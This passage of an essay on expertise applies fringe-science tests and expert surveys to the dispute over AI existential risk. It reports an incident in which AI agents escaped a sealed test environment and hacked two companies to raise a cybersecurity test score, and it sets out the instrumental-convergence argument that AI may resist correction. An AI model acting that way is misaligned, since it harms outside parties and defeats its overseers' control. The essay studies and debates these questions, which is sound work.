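Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, tried to say more about the choice between fields. Bartlett interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended their conferences. People in fringe physics differed from the mainstream in what they were trying to do, rather than in their credentials. At least nine of the 23 speakers listed for a 2014 meeting in Baltimore had doctoral-level degrees in physics or a related subject, and fringe papers can look like any others.

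Mainstream science, on this account, balances the authority of shared assumptions against individual originality. The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn called this balance the essential tension. Six features suggest that an activity belongs to the fringe:

- **Oblique orientation.** The work addresses the public instead of other scientists, as astrology does.
- **Norm violation.** Somebody pays for research in order to fabricate doubt, as tobacco and oil companies did.
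- **Revolutionary intent.** People set out to change what counts as evidence, or to overturn as much as they can. Einstein changed physics a great deal, but only where he thought he had to.
- **Being past its sell-by date.** Scientists have lost interest in a claim they once debated, without ever quite refuting it. University parapsychology is the standard example.
- **Primary opposition.** The main purpose is to oppose a mainstream field.
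- **Pathological individualism.** People value their own originality and reject collective judgement. One fringe society accepted no authority "except logic and empirical data", and on that principle nobody could trust anyone else's measurements.

A government may also face a dispute in a respectable field where the disagreement is not real. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and issuing a press release. Newspapers report it, worried citizens demand a ban and scientists object, so there appears to be a controversy. Weinel proposes four conditions for a genuine controversy, each with a case that fails it.

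1. **The claim must be continuous with science.** In 2000 South Africa's health minister circulated a book chapter that blamed HIV on the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA.
2. **Whoever starts the dispute must have relevant expertise.** In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned the safety of AZT, a drug that roughly halves the transmission of HIV from mother to child. He had got his information almost entirely from reading, some of it on the websites of a small group who denied that HIV causes AIDS.
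3. **Somebody must have done work that supports the claim.** When Wakefield raised his alarm about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 1998, his own paper, on twelve children, stated that it had not proved an association.
4. **The experts must still be arguing about it.** In 1992 the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied Congress against funding LIGO, and could cite published papers saying that his cheaper detectors were sensitive enough. His colleagues had already rejected the claim in the 1980s, mostly by word of mouth at conferences.

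A dispute that fails any one of these conditions is counterfeit, though the claim might still turn out to be true. Caudill (2020) explains in *Expertise in Political Contexts* that the conditions apply only to the technical phase. If Mbeki had refused AZT because he did not want South Africa to depend on foreign drug companies, his refusal would have been a matter for political debate.

The condition about who starts a dispute seems too strict. A disagreement among specialists can be real even if a politician without expertise was the first to draw attention to it. In Mbeki's case, the absence of a live dispute among specialists is a better reason for ignoring the claim than his lack of training.

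### Both sides under the same tests

Each side in the dispute over AI risk has accused the other of something like this. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes studies of existential risk as a mixture of science fiction, religious longing, dubious research and the interests of the technology industry. Some who fear AI would say that companies play down its dangers as tobacco companies played down those of smoking. A fair test has to apply the same questions to both sides.

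Neither side does well on oblique orientation. The 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence for the general public. Sceptics also make their case mostly in the media, and Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly publications that make a rigorous case against the risk, with exceptions such as a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Much of the debate also takes place on blogs. Collins and colleagues count an individual's blog as a sign of pathological individualism because nobody reviews it before it appears, a standard that would place nearly the whole dispute on the fringe.

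That would be a mistake, for a reason they give themselves. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted the missing steps of a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never submitted them to a journal. They do not count Perelman as fringe, because he put the proof where other mathematicians would be sure to examine it. The test is whether a claim gets informed criticism that its author has to take account of. Some blog posts about AI pass this test, and some journal articles probably don't.

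The scarcity of scholarly criticism could mean that sceptics have no good arguments, or that many machine learning researchers thought the idea too weak to be worth a paper, as physicists thought of Weber's claims. Leonid Grischuk did publish a refutation of Weber in 1992, but according to Weinel it was really meant for Congress, since other physicists needed no convincing. Counting papers would have suggested that physicists were still debating Weber's claims that year, when they had already rejected them. Surveys of researchers are a better guide to whether they are still arguing about AI.

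As for supporting work, the case for AI risk has more of it in some places than in others. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the risk that people misuse AI from the risk that AI pursues goals of its own. For misuse they cite an experiment from 2022 in which researchers took a system designed to find medicines and got it to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. The argument about AI's own goals is more theoretical, and goes roughly like this:

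1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do, so its goal may differ from ours.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and prevents others from changing the goal.
3. AI that can improve itself might become far more capable than people in a short time.
4. When people notice the mistake and try to correct it, the system will have reasons to resist and may be able to do so successfully.

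Weinel accepts theoretical work as support, so this argument is enough to make the dispute genuine, though not to make its conclusion probable. The conclusion depends heavily on the third step, and Grba fairly objects that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an influential book on the subject, assumes superintelligence is possible without explaining how it would come about. Grba is less convincing in saying that there is no reason to expect software with a preset goal to make domination its ultimate purpose, because the second step treats control only as a means, one that would be useful for nearly any purpose. Grba also documents at length the influence of science fiction on AI researchers, but that influence is not evidence against what they believe.

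How much support a sceptic has to give depends on the claim. A sceptic who says the argument has gaps only needs to point them out. But Mitchell's "very unlikely" is an estimate, so it needs support just as Christiano's even odds do.

Many critics also suspect bad faith, because they think talk of extinction attracts investment to AI companies and lets their executives dominate the debate about regulation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that although investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. This seems right, although one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. On the other side, Nick Clegg was an executive at Meta when he told people to concentrate on current problems. Both have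 an interest in the outcome, and so do most people who know much about AI. The tobacco case was different because an executive had written that "doubt is our product". Similar evidence would be needed to show that either side's position in the AI dispute is a fabrication.

The other signs of a fringe do not fit well. AI safety researchers are hardly revolutionaries, since they want to keep machine learning and make it safer. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back at least to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, but scientists have become more interested in it since then. Some sceptical arguments, especially those about what AI cannot do, can become outdated within a year or two. Most sceptics are not primarily oppositional either, because opposing one claim is ordinary scientific criticism, though a critic who rejects all research on existential risk comes closer.

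So the tests exclude neither side. They rule out claims about the Illuminati and kiwi fruit, but few governments needed help rejecting those. The closest parallel to AI risk in physics may be what Collins and colleagues call the "marshy ground" between mainstream and fringe. Their example is the study of what quantum theory means, which many physicists once considered disreputable but which later proved valuable for quantum computing. They admit that extending their analysis to such areas will be harder.

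Gradowski (2024) argues in *Fringe Theories* that intolerance of fringe theories harms science, because scientists at first ridiculed many theories they now accept, which delayed important research. This is a good reason not to use these tests to decide what researchers may study, but a weaker reason for a legislature to listen to everybody, since a legislature has limited time and most fringe theories are never accepted.

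### Whether the field is too young for a core-set

One might object that it is too early to say who the experts are. Scientists have studied gravity for centuries, while research on AI takeover is recent and its subject does not exist yet. If a core-set requires a settled community with long shared experience, AI takeover may not have one, and so may have no experts.

This objection fails for the Golem questions. A core-set forms around a dispute and does not need a long-established field. Weber invented his gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s, and by the 1970s a core-set was arguing about whether they had detected anything. Its members brought skills from older parts of physics. Researchers who test models for deception likewise bring skills from machine learning and computer security. They can repeat one another's tests and find mistakes in them, which is most of what a core-set does.

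The objection has more force for the question of whether an AI system will take control of a society. Nobody has done an experiment on this, and experiments on single models bear on it only through further assumptions about how companies will use the models and what governments will permit. Another thirty years of research would improve the experiments without removing those assumptions, so the field's age is not the real difficulty. Climate science is much older and also has no core-set for the politics of 2060.

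There are several smaller core-sets, or the beginnings of them. Some people know how training can produce a goal that nobody intended. Others know how companies behave in a race, or how governments have enforced limits on dangerous technologies. Each group can make mistakes about its own part that its members could discover. But estimating the chance of a takeover requires combining the parts, and no group yet has much experience of doing that. Christiano and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel each had to do it anyway. On the parts outside their own work, they are in much the same position as the scientists whom Collins and Evans grouped with the citizens.

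## Machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers

Machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers have the best claim to supply the technical parts of an estimate, but they disagree about whose knowledge counts. Many machine learning researchers think that the people who build AI know best what it can do. Many safety researchers reply that building a system is a different job from studying its dangers. Many people, including Christiano, have done both jobs, so the two groups overlap, but this hasn't settled the disagreement.

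### The builders and the "wrong experts"

The builders' best argument is their tacit knowledge. Someone who has trained hundreds of models has seen failures that were never published and has learned which impressive results to distrust. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, borrows a distinction from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People with an engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. People with a philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced AI and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with today's systems. A builder can fairly say that experiments soon expose an engineer's mistakes, while a mistake in a thought experiment can go uncorrected for decades.

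The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the opposite case, the "wrong experts" argument. He argues that AI researchers typically specialize in one branch, such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts in the others, including safety. Similarly, he writes, "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

Machine learning researchers differ from AI safety researchers much as software developers differ from security specialists. Developers try to make a program work for ordinary users, and they can have long, successful careers without learning to ask what an attacker could make it do, as security specialists must. But security specialists can prove their skill by breaking into a system, and safety researchers can't cause an AI takeover to prove theirs. They need another way to show that they know more about AI risk than the people who build the systems.

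### What each group is expert in

In Collins and Evans's terms, machine learning researchers have contributory expertise on how AI systems work. They have at most referred expertise on loss of control, meaning experience carried over from another field, like that of the high-energy physicists who managed a gravitational-wave project. Such experience can mislead. Someone who has spent a career making image classifiers more accurate may have the wrong instincts about agents that act unsupervised for days.

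Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most prominent cases. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun, according to Field, thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. The three have much the same contributory expertise, so it can hardly explain their disagreement, and the prize is no more a reason to accept Hinton's view than LeCun's. Bengio has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, which has probably given him interactional expertise in safety research too, and that is a better reason than the prize to listen to him about loss of control.

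Safety researchers have contributory expertise of their own, which is easiest to see in the experimental parts of the field. *TASTE*, a study by Baig, Joren and Benton that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes three of these. Researchers on AI control look for ways to keep a system harmless in hostile or unfamiliar situations. Others build "model organisms", models in which they deliberately produce a fault to study how it arises. Researchers on scalable oversight try to keep models honest and helpful once the models are better than people at the task.

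An outsider could not do AI safety research on the first day, and some of it can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that public benchmarks already measure many failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures, and the best methods reduced them significantly. Benchmarks that can rank the agents' methods can also rank people's, so researchers in this part of the field can demonstrate their skill.

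Nobody has contributory expertise in loss of control, because it hasn't happened. Safety researchers' expertise on it is also referred, though from a nearer field. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how near that field is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents broke out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

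Safety researchers had named this pattern instrumental convergence well before 2026. The term describes the tendency of systems with quite different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. Nobody had asked the agents to seek internet access, but it was useful for getting a high score. The concept therefore seems to apply to real systems, which critics of the philosophical approach had reason to doubt. Still, running a country would take far more than hacking two companies for a test score, and safety researchers have no experiments on most of the steps in between.

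### How often safety researchers agree with one another

Much of safety research has no benchmark. Researchers have to judge which problems will matter in future systems and which projects are worth months of work, and they will not find out soon whether they judged well. *TASTE* has some evidence on whether they at least agree with each other. Baig and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI models could evaluate research proposals, but they needed human experts to compare the models with.

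Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 prompts. For each prompt, four researchers read the proposals, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and noted how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers who had not been in the same discussion.

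| Which preferences they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final benchmark | 77% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, so the 77% agreement rate applies to comparisons that at least one researcher found easy.

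The low figures probably make the researchers look worse than they are. They had 90 minutes for five prompts with three proposals each, or six minutes a proposal, and some proposals were outside their areas. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the team also posted *TASTE*, doubted that the set-up allowed a considered opinion. In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

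The 68% is the most interesting result. After discussion, researchers who felt sure of a preference tended to agree with colleagues they had not talked to, which they could not have done by guessing. So safety researchers seem to share some judgement and to have some sense of when they are using it, although the figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

Safety researchers can be experts without agreeing, and agreeing would not make them right. But much of what a research community passes on is a sense of which projects are worth doing, and this evidence suggests that safety researchers do not yet share much of that sense. It would help to compare their results with those of ten physicists given fifteen physics proposals and an hour and a half.

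### What machine learning researchers believe

The best-known evidence about machine learning researchers comes from a survey in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in any of six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) answered. The team paid respondents, sent reminders and described the topic vaguely in the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI.

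All respondents estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. But 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of the respondents who answered a question about safety research, 70% wanted society to give it more priority.

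The exact figures are not very reliable. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%, even though the second scenario is only one form of the first and so can't be more likely. The dates were also inconsistent. The combined forecast was an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that it could take over every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

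The survey also bears on the claim that builders know best what AI can do. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Less than three years later an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result that Baig and colleagues cite. Builders may well know best what existing systems can do, but their knowledge evidently doesn't extend very far into the future. Safety researchers might have done no better. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call their respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

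Critics have suspected that worried researchers were keener to take part and so raised the survey's risk estimates. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, replies in its *FAQ* that only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%.

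The median stays the same when only the less engaged respondents are counted, which removes most of the suspicion that enthusiasts biased it. But a median drawn from these respondents is hardly an expert judgement. The least engaged of them chose an option that gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example. In Collins and Evans's diagram, these respondents belong with the scientists outside the core-set, who know the dispute from conversation and the press.

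AI Impacts makes a more modest and better claim for the survey, which is that it disproved the common assertion that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If true, that assertion would have been a strong reason for everyone else not to worry. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the *FAQ*, so people still quote the 2023 figures, which are old for a field that has changed so much since.

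### Whether knowledge raises concern

Field wanted to know why experts disagree about AI risk, and whether they know the safety literature. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 people took the survey. About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the small group of safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that also supported Field's work.

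Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of safety research. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that figure is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements show roughly where the groups differ.

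| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

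Every average Field gives for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, so the first column probably describes only seven people and should be read with caution.

The groups hardly differ on self-preservation, though it might seem central to their disagreement. They differ much more on whether existing methods can produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Machine learning researchers, who build these systems, should be better placed to judge what AI can do, but progress since the survey has favored the safety researchers' view. The groups may disagree about AI's dangers partly because they disagree about its capabilities.

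Field also found that people who knew the safety terms were less likely to think the risks were overstated. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, sceptics should read more, and their opinions count for less until they have. But the same correlation would appear if worried people sought out the literature and everybody else ignored it.

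The correlation is weak. For instrumental convergence it is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Seven or so safety researchers, who all know the terms and nearly all worry about AI risk, could produce much of that. Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding. Of the same respondents, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its data, though many of them presumably do this in their work. 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so quite a few must have accepted a version of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

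Field ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing whether knowledge raises concern. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents' concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading adds very little knowledge, though, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

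The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys allow a rougher test on a larger scale. Between them, ChatGPT came out and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI, so most researchers must have heard more about the risks than before. Yet the share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the average estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The average answer to the question directly about extinction barely moved. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, but again it is unclear whether the thinking led to the worry or the reverse.

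Some safety researchers say they entered the field because they were already worried about AI. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google writes of having "dedicated my career to AGI safety and alignment" out of a belief that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, were famous for building neural networks long before they were known for warning about them. LeCun was also famous for building them, but he never joined in the warnings.

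The evidence slightly favours selection but does not rule out an effect of knowledge. A study could tell us more by randomly assigning students to a long course on AI safety and asking about their views before and after. Selection also affects both groups. People who find the idea of a takeover absurd have no reason to leave ordinary machine learning or read the safety literature, which partly explains why those who remain are calm. A head count within either group is therefore poor evidence, as it was with Ruth and Daniel's colleagues.

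### Whether distance lends enchantment

Collins found that scientists at the centre of a dispute tend to be less certain than those further out. Applied to AI risk, this would mean that safety researchers are less certain than others. Field's averages seem to contradict this, because those for safety researchers lie near the ends of the scale and those for everyone else lie near the middle. But an average near the middle can come from people who are confident in opposite directions, and the answers were widely spread. Strong disagreement can also express doubt, as when someone rejects the statement that we can *always* turn AI off because they don't think it is guaranteed.

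Polls of the public do not help much either, because people can want a risk to be a priority without being at all sure that it will happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two earlier surveys that used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed the following year.

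Individual researchers don't fit the pattern well. Yampolskiy and LeCun have both spent their careers in the field, yet Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and LeCun puts it below 1%. Collins's explanation may show why. Members of a core-set develop doubts by hearing one another's objections, which requires the two sides to meet. Field's respondents fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of those who answered the question attributed people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. If each side thinks the other has failed to understand, each knows the other's case mostly from a distance and can stay certain of its own.

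### The employees' letter

The two groups do meet at AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement on the automation of AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's capacity to understand or control the resulting systems (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

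*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the signature list from that day, which has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The next day, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported over 1,200 signatures, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324.

One can see the signatories as experience-based experts, much as Collins and Evans saw the Cumbrian sheep farmers. Many hold doctorates, but their relevant expertise, which no degree certifies, comes from working with models before release and watching how their companies behave under pressure. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, writes of having seen how the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". The chance of losing control depends partly on such institutional facts, and a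 professor of machine learning has no comparable experience of them. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google evaluating what AI can do, calls the recent pace a shock.

The signatories' experience varies widely. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but also a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive. An account executive has no special knowledge of how training shapes a model's goals, but may know well how fast customers leave a company that falls behind. Counting all the signatures as technical opinions would be a mistake, and so would discarding those from sales staff.

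The signatories are also interested parties, though their interests could pull either way, since a slowdown might cost them money or protect the leading companies from new competitors. Signing did not take much defiance either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, and thezvi quotes an OpenAI statement that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. A letter that employers endorse is weaker evidence than a warning they would have preferred to suppress. Swante Scholz of Google came closer to giving such a warning when he wrote, under his own name, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

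A signature does not show how likely the signatory thinks a disaster is. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories are asking for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and that they disagree with each other. Hadfield does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a badly planned attempt to slow down could do more harm than good, and signed so that somebody would plan it properly. Michael Tontchev of Meta says "you will just lose" against a rogue superintelligence, as you would if you played chess against one.

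The list also leaves out the views of people who did not sign. Google is far larger than Anthropic but supplied barely a third as many names. Perhaps Anthropic's staff have seen more that alarms them, people who were already alarmed prefer to work there, or signing is easier when the chief executive has signed. In a week, the companies could hold a secret ballot of all their technical staff, with a question about the probability of losing control. The results would help to separate these explanations.

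## Social scientists and the test of interactional expertise

Much of what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* know is about companies, which some social scientists study. Others study governments, markets or scientists. A social scientist who asks to be heard on AI may therefore be claiming any of several kinds of expertise, and having one does not guarantee having another.

### What a social scientist can claim to know

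A sociologist of science can claim to know how experts come to agree, which is the expertise of Collins and Evans's Owls. This expertise can help answer questions such as whether machine learning researchers are really divided about an AI takeover, and whether worried researchers and sceptics mean the same thing by "control", but it can't help answer whether a takeover will happen.

Other social scientists have contributory expertise on institutions and behaviour. A specialist in arms control may know how governments have cheated on treaties, and a sociologist of organisations may know what managers do with bad news shortly before a product launch. They can help judge whether a company ahead of its rivals would stop after an alarming test. Since AI takeover is a question for reflexive historical science, any estimate of its probability depends partly on such judgements. But their expertise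 is as narrow as that of other experts, and an economist who studies wages has no special knowledge of how generals would use AI.

Interactional expertise in machine learning is rarer. A social scientist who had it could judge whether a company's tests support its claim that a model is honest. Collins (2024) observes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that sociologists tend to study how people receive and interpret AI, and that few contribute to the science. Most have probably never needed to talk to engineers the way engineers talk to each other.

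An argument from 2000 illustrates the standard. Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype was already about as quiet as the planned four-kilometre detectors would have to be, so the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the large detectors would need. Barish said it had not, and conceded that the technique might add noise, though only of a boring kind. Few outsiders would have known to ask that question. Collins still thought the decision belonged to Barish, because "nothing turns on what I think".

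Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reprint this exchange and discuss a possible exception. Collins had imagined a case in which gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines. Physicists would then have reason to report small doubts that they normally discount, and an outsider fluent in the physics could press them to do so. AI risk is much closer to this imagined case than to real gravitational-wave physics, so a social scientist who had mastered the engineers' language could be very useful, though it is hard to tell who has mastered it.

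### How an imitation game works

The imitation game began as a parlour game in which a judge put written questions to a man and a woman, both hidden, one of whom pretended to be the other. Alan Turing adapted it in 1950 as a test for computers. In the late 1980s Collins ran games to try to show that women are better than men at spotting men who pretend to be women, but he did not succeed. From 2004 he and Evans used the game to test for interactional expertise. In their version, the judge belongs to some group, questions another member and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart.

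The first experiments tested colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, whereas most people without perfect pitch have spent little time among people who have it. If fluency comes from conversation, the colour-blind should pass as people with normal vision, and people without perfect pitch should be caught pretending to have it. The results matched this prediction. In later games, blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, since the blind live among the sighted and hear them talk.

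Researchers usually summarise a set of games with the identification ratio:

(right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ (right + wrong + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that the judges always found the pretender, and 0 means that they did no better than chance.

Collins himself is the best-known pretender. Collins (2016), *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a test published in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine others in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The ratio, correct guesses minus wrong ones divided by the number of judges, is therefore −2/9, or about −0.22.

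This is impressive for someone without a physics degree who could not do the calculations. But the organisers had banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about personal matters such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and an editor removed obvious signs of style. The test showed that Collins could discuss the physics, which is what interactional expertise means, but it did not measure whether he could do physics himself.

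By 2015 Collins was attending only about one physics meeting a year, and he took a harder test to see how much he had forgotten. Nine people each answered eight new questions. Markers who didn't know who had written each answer gave it 1 to 4 points, so the maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
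| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Three other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The other physicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave group, and one had attended its seminars and reviewed papers for years. They still scored hardly better than the social scientists. This supports Collins and Evans's low opinion of scientists from neighbouring fields, which otherwise seems too harsh. But three people are a small sample, and the questions were about details of one kind of detector.

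The social scientists gave everyone about the same score, so they could not tell an expert from a colleague who was guessing. This result is more worrying for a legislator, because it means that an imitation game needs judges from the field in question, and someone must already have decided who those judges are.

Collins gave himself the highest score, then looked into the answers where he and the physicists differed. One question was why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, which pulls slightly on the mirrors. He was sure he was right until he asked around. His answer had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since come to worry more about tiny ripples in the ground.

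He felt the loss of his familiarity with the physicists more strongly. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, he kept 104 of the emails that physicists exchanged in the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew about 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40, and so would have known how seriously to take each message. He thought a few conversations could restore his understanding of the noise, but getting to know the people again would take years.

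Interactional expertise presumably goes out of date faster in machine learning. A social scientist who spent 2022 among the builders of language models learned to talk about models that few people still use. Anyone who claims interactional expertise in the field should say when they last spent time in it.

### Whether talk is enough

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can understand a practice without taking part in it. Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies, because people understand things like chairs through having bodies that sit. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently about a world she had hardly handled. Dreyfus and Evan Selinger replied that even Madeleine had a body with a front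 and a back, and had learned from having it.

Collins and Evans answer with the separation principle, which distinguishes what a group needs from what one of its members needs. A society in which nobody could sit would never develop our talk about chairs, but one person who can't sit can learn that talk from everybody else. Likewise, there would be no language of tennis without players, though someone who never plays can come to understand the game by talking to them. This understanding decays without fresh contact with practitioners, as Collins's did.

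Collins and Evans's "strong interactional hypothesis" holds that someone who has learned a field purely through talk can, in principle, become as fluent as its practitioners in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe this. They tested blind people partly to find out where the hypothesis failed, and were surprised when it didn't. They admit that it is hard to prove or refute, because someone who fails may have had too little conversation, and someone who passes may have learned in other ways. They also now think it needs modifying for some conditions present from birth that affect early brain development.

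The reply works against the claim that people must practise something to talk sensibly about it. But Collins and Evans define understanding as whatever shows up in conversation, so part of their argument is true by definition. Someone who trains models may look at a graph and sense that something has gone wrong before they can say what. If they can later explain that judgement to a colleague, a sociologist who hears the explanation can learn it too, but if they can't, no imitation game will show that the sociologist lacks it. This is probably a smaller problem for machine learning than for rock climbing, because so much of machine learning work is reading, writing and arguing about results.

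Few social scientists will sit such a test, so Collins and Evans suggest questions to ask instead. Could the person pass under ideal conditions, and if not, where would they fail? How long have they spent talking with the core-set? Can they tell, without being told, which publications the specialists take seriously? In 1996, for example, Joseph Weber published a respectable-looking paper linking his old gravitational-wave findings to gamma-ray bursts, but when Collins asked physicists about it, he found that he was the only one who had read it.

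That last question would be a good one to ask a social scientist who writes about AI. The field produces far more papers than anyone can read, and an outsider can't easily tell which ones researchers are still arguing about and which they have quietly dropped.

Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy prefer a looser definition, which requires only that someone interact "interestingly" and productively with experts. They want more people to contribute to science. Collins and Evans object that the parents who blamed a vaccine for their children's autism would believe they met this standard. They have a point, and it also applies to AI, since almost any intelligent person can interact interestingly with engineers after a few months of interviewing them.

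### The prestigious commentators of 2014 to 2018

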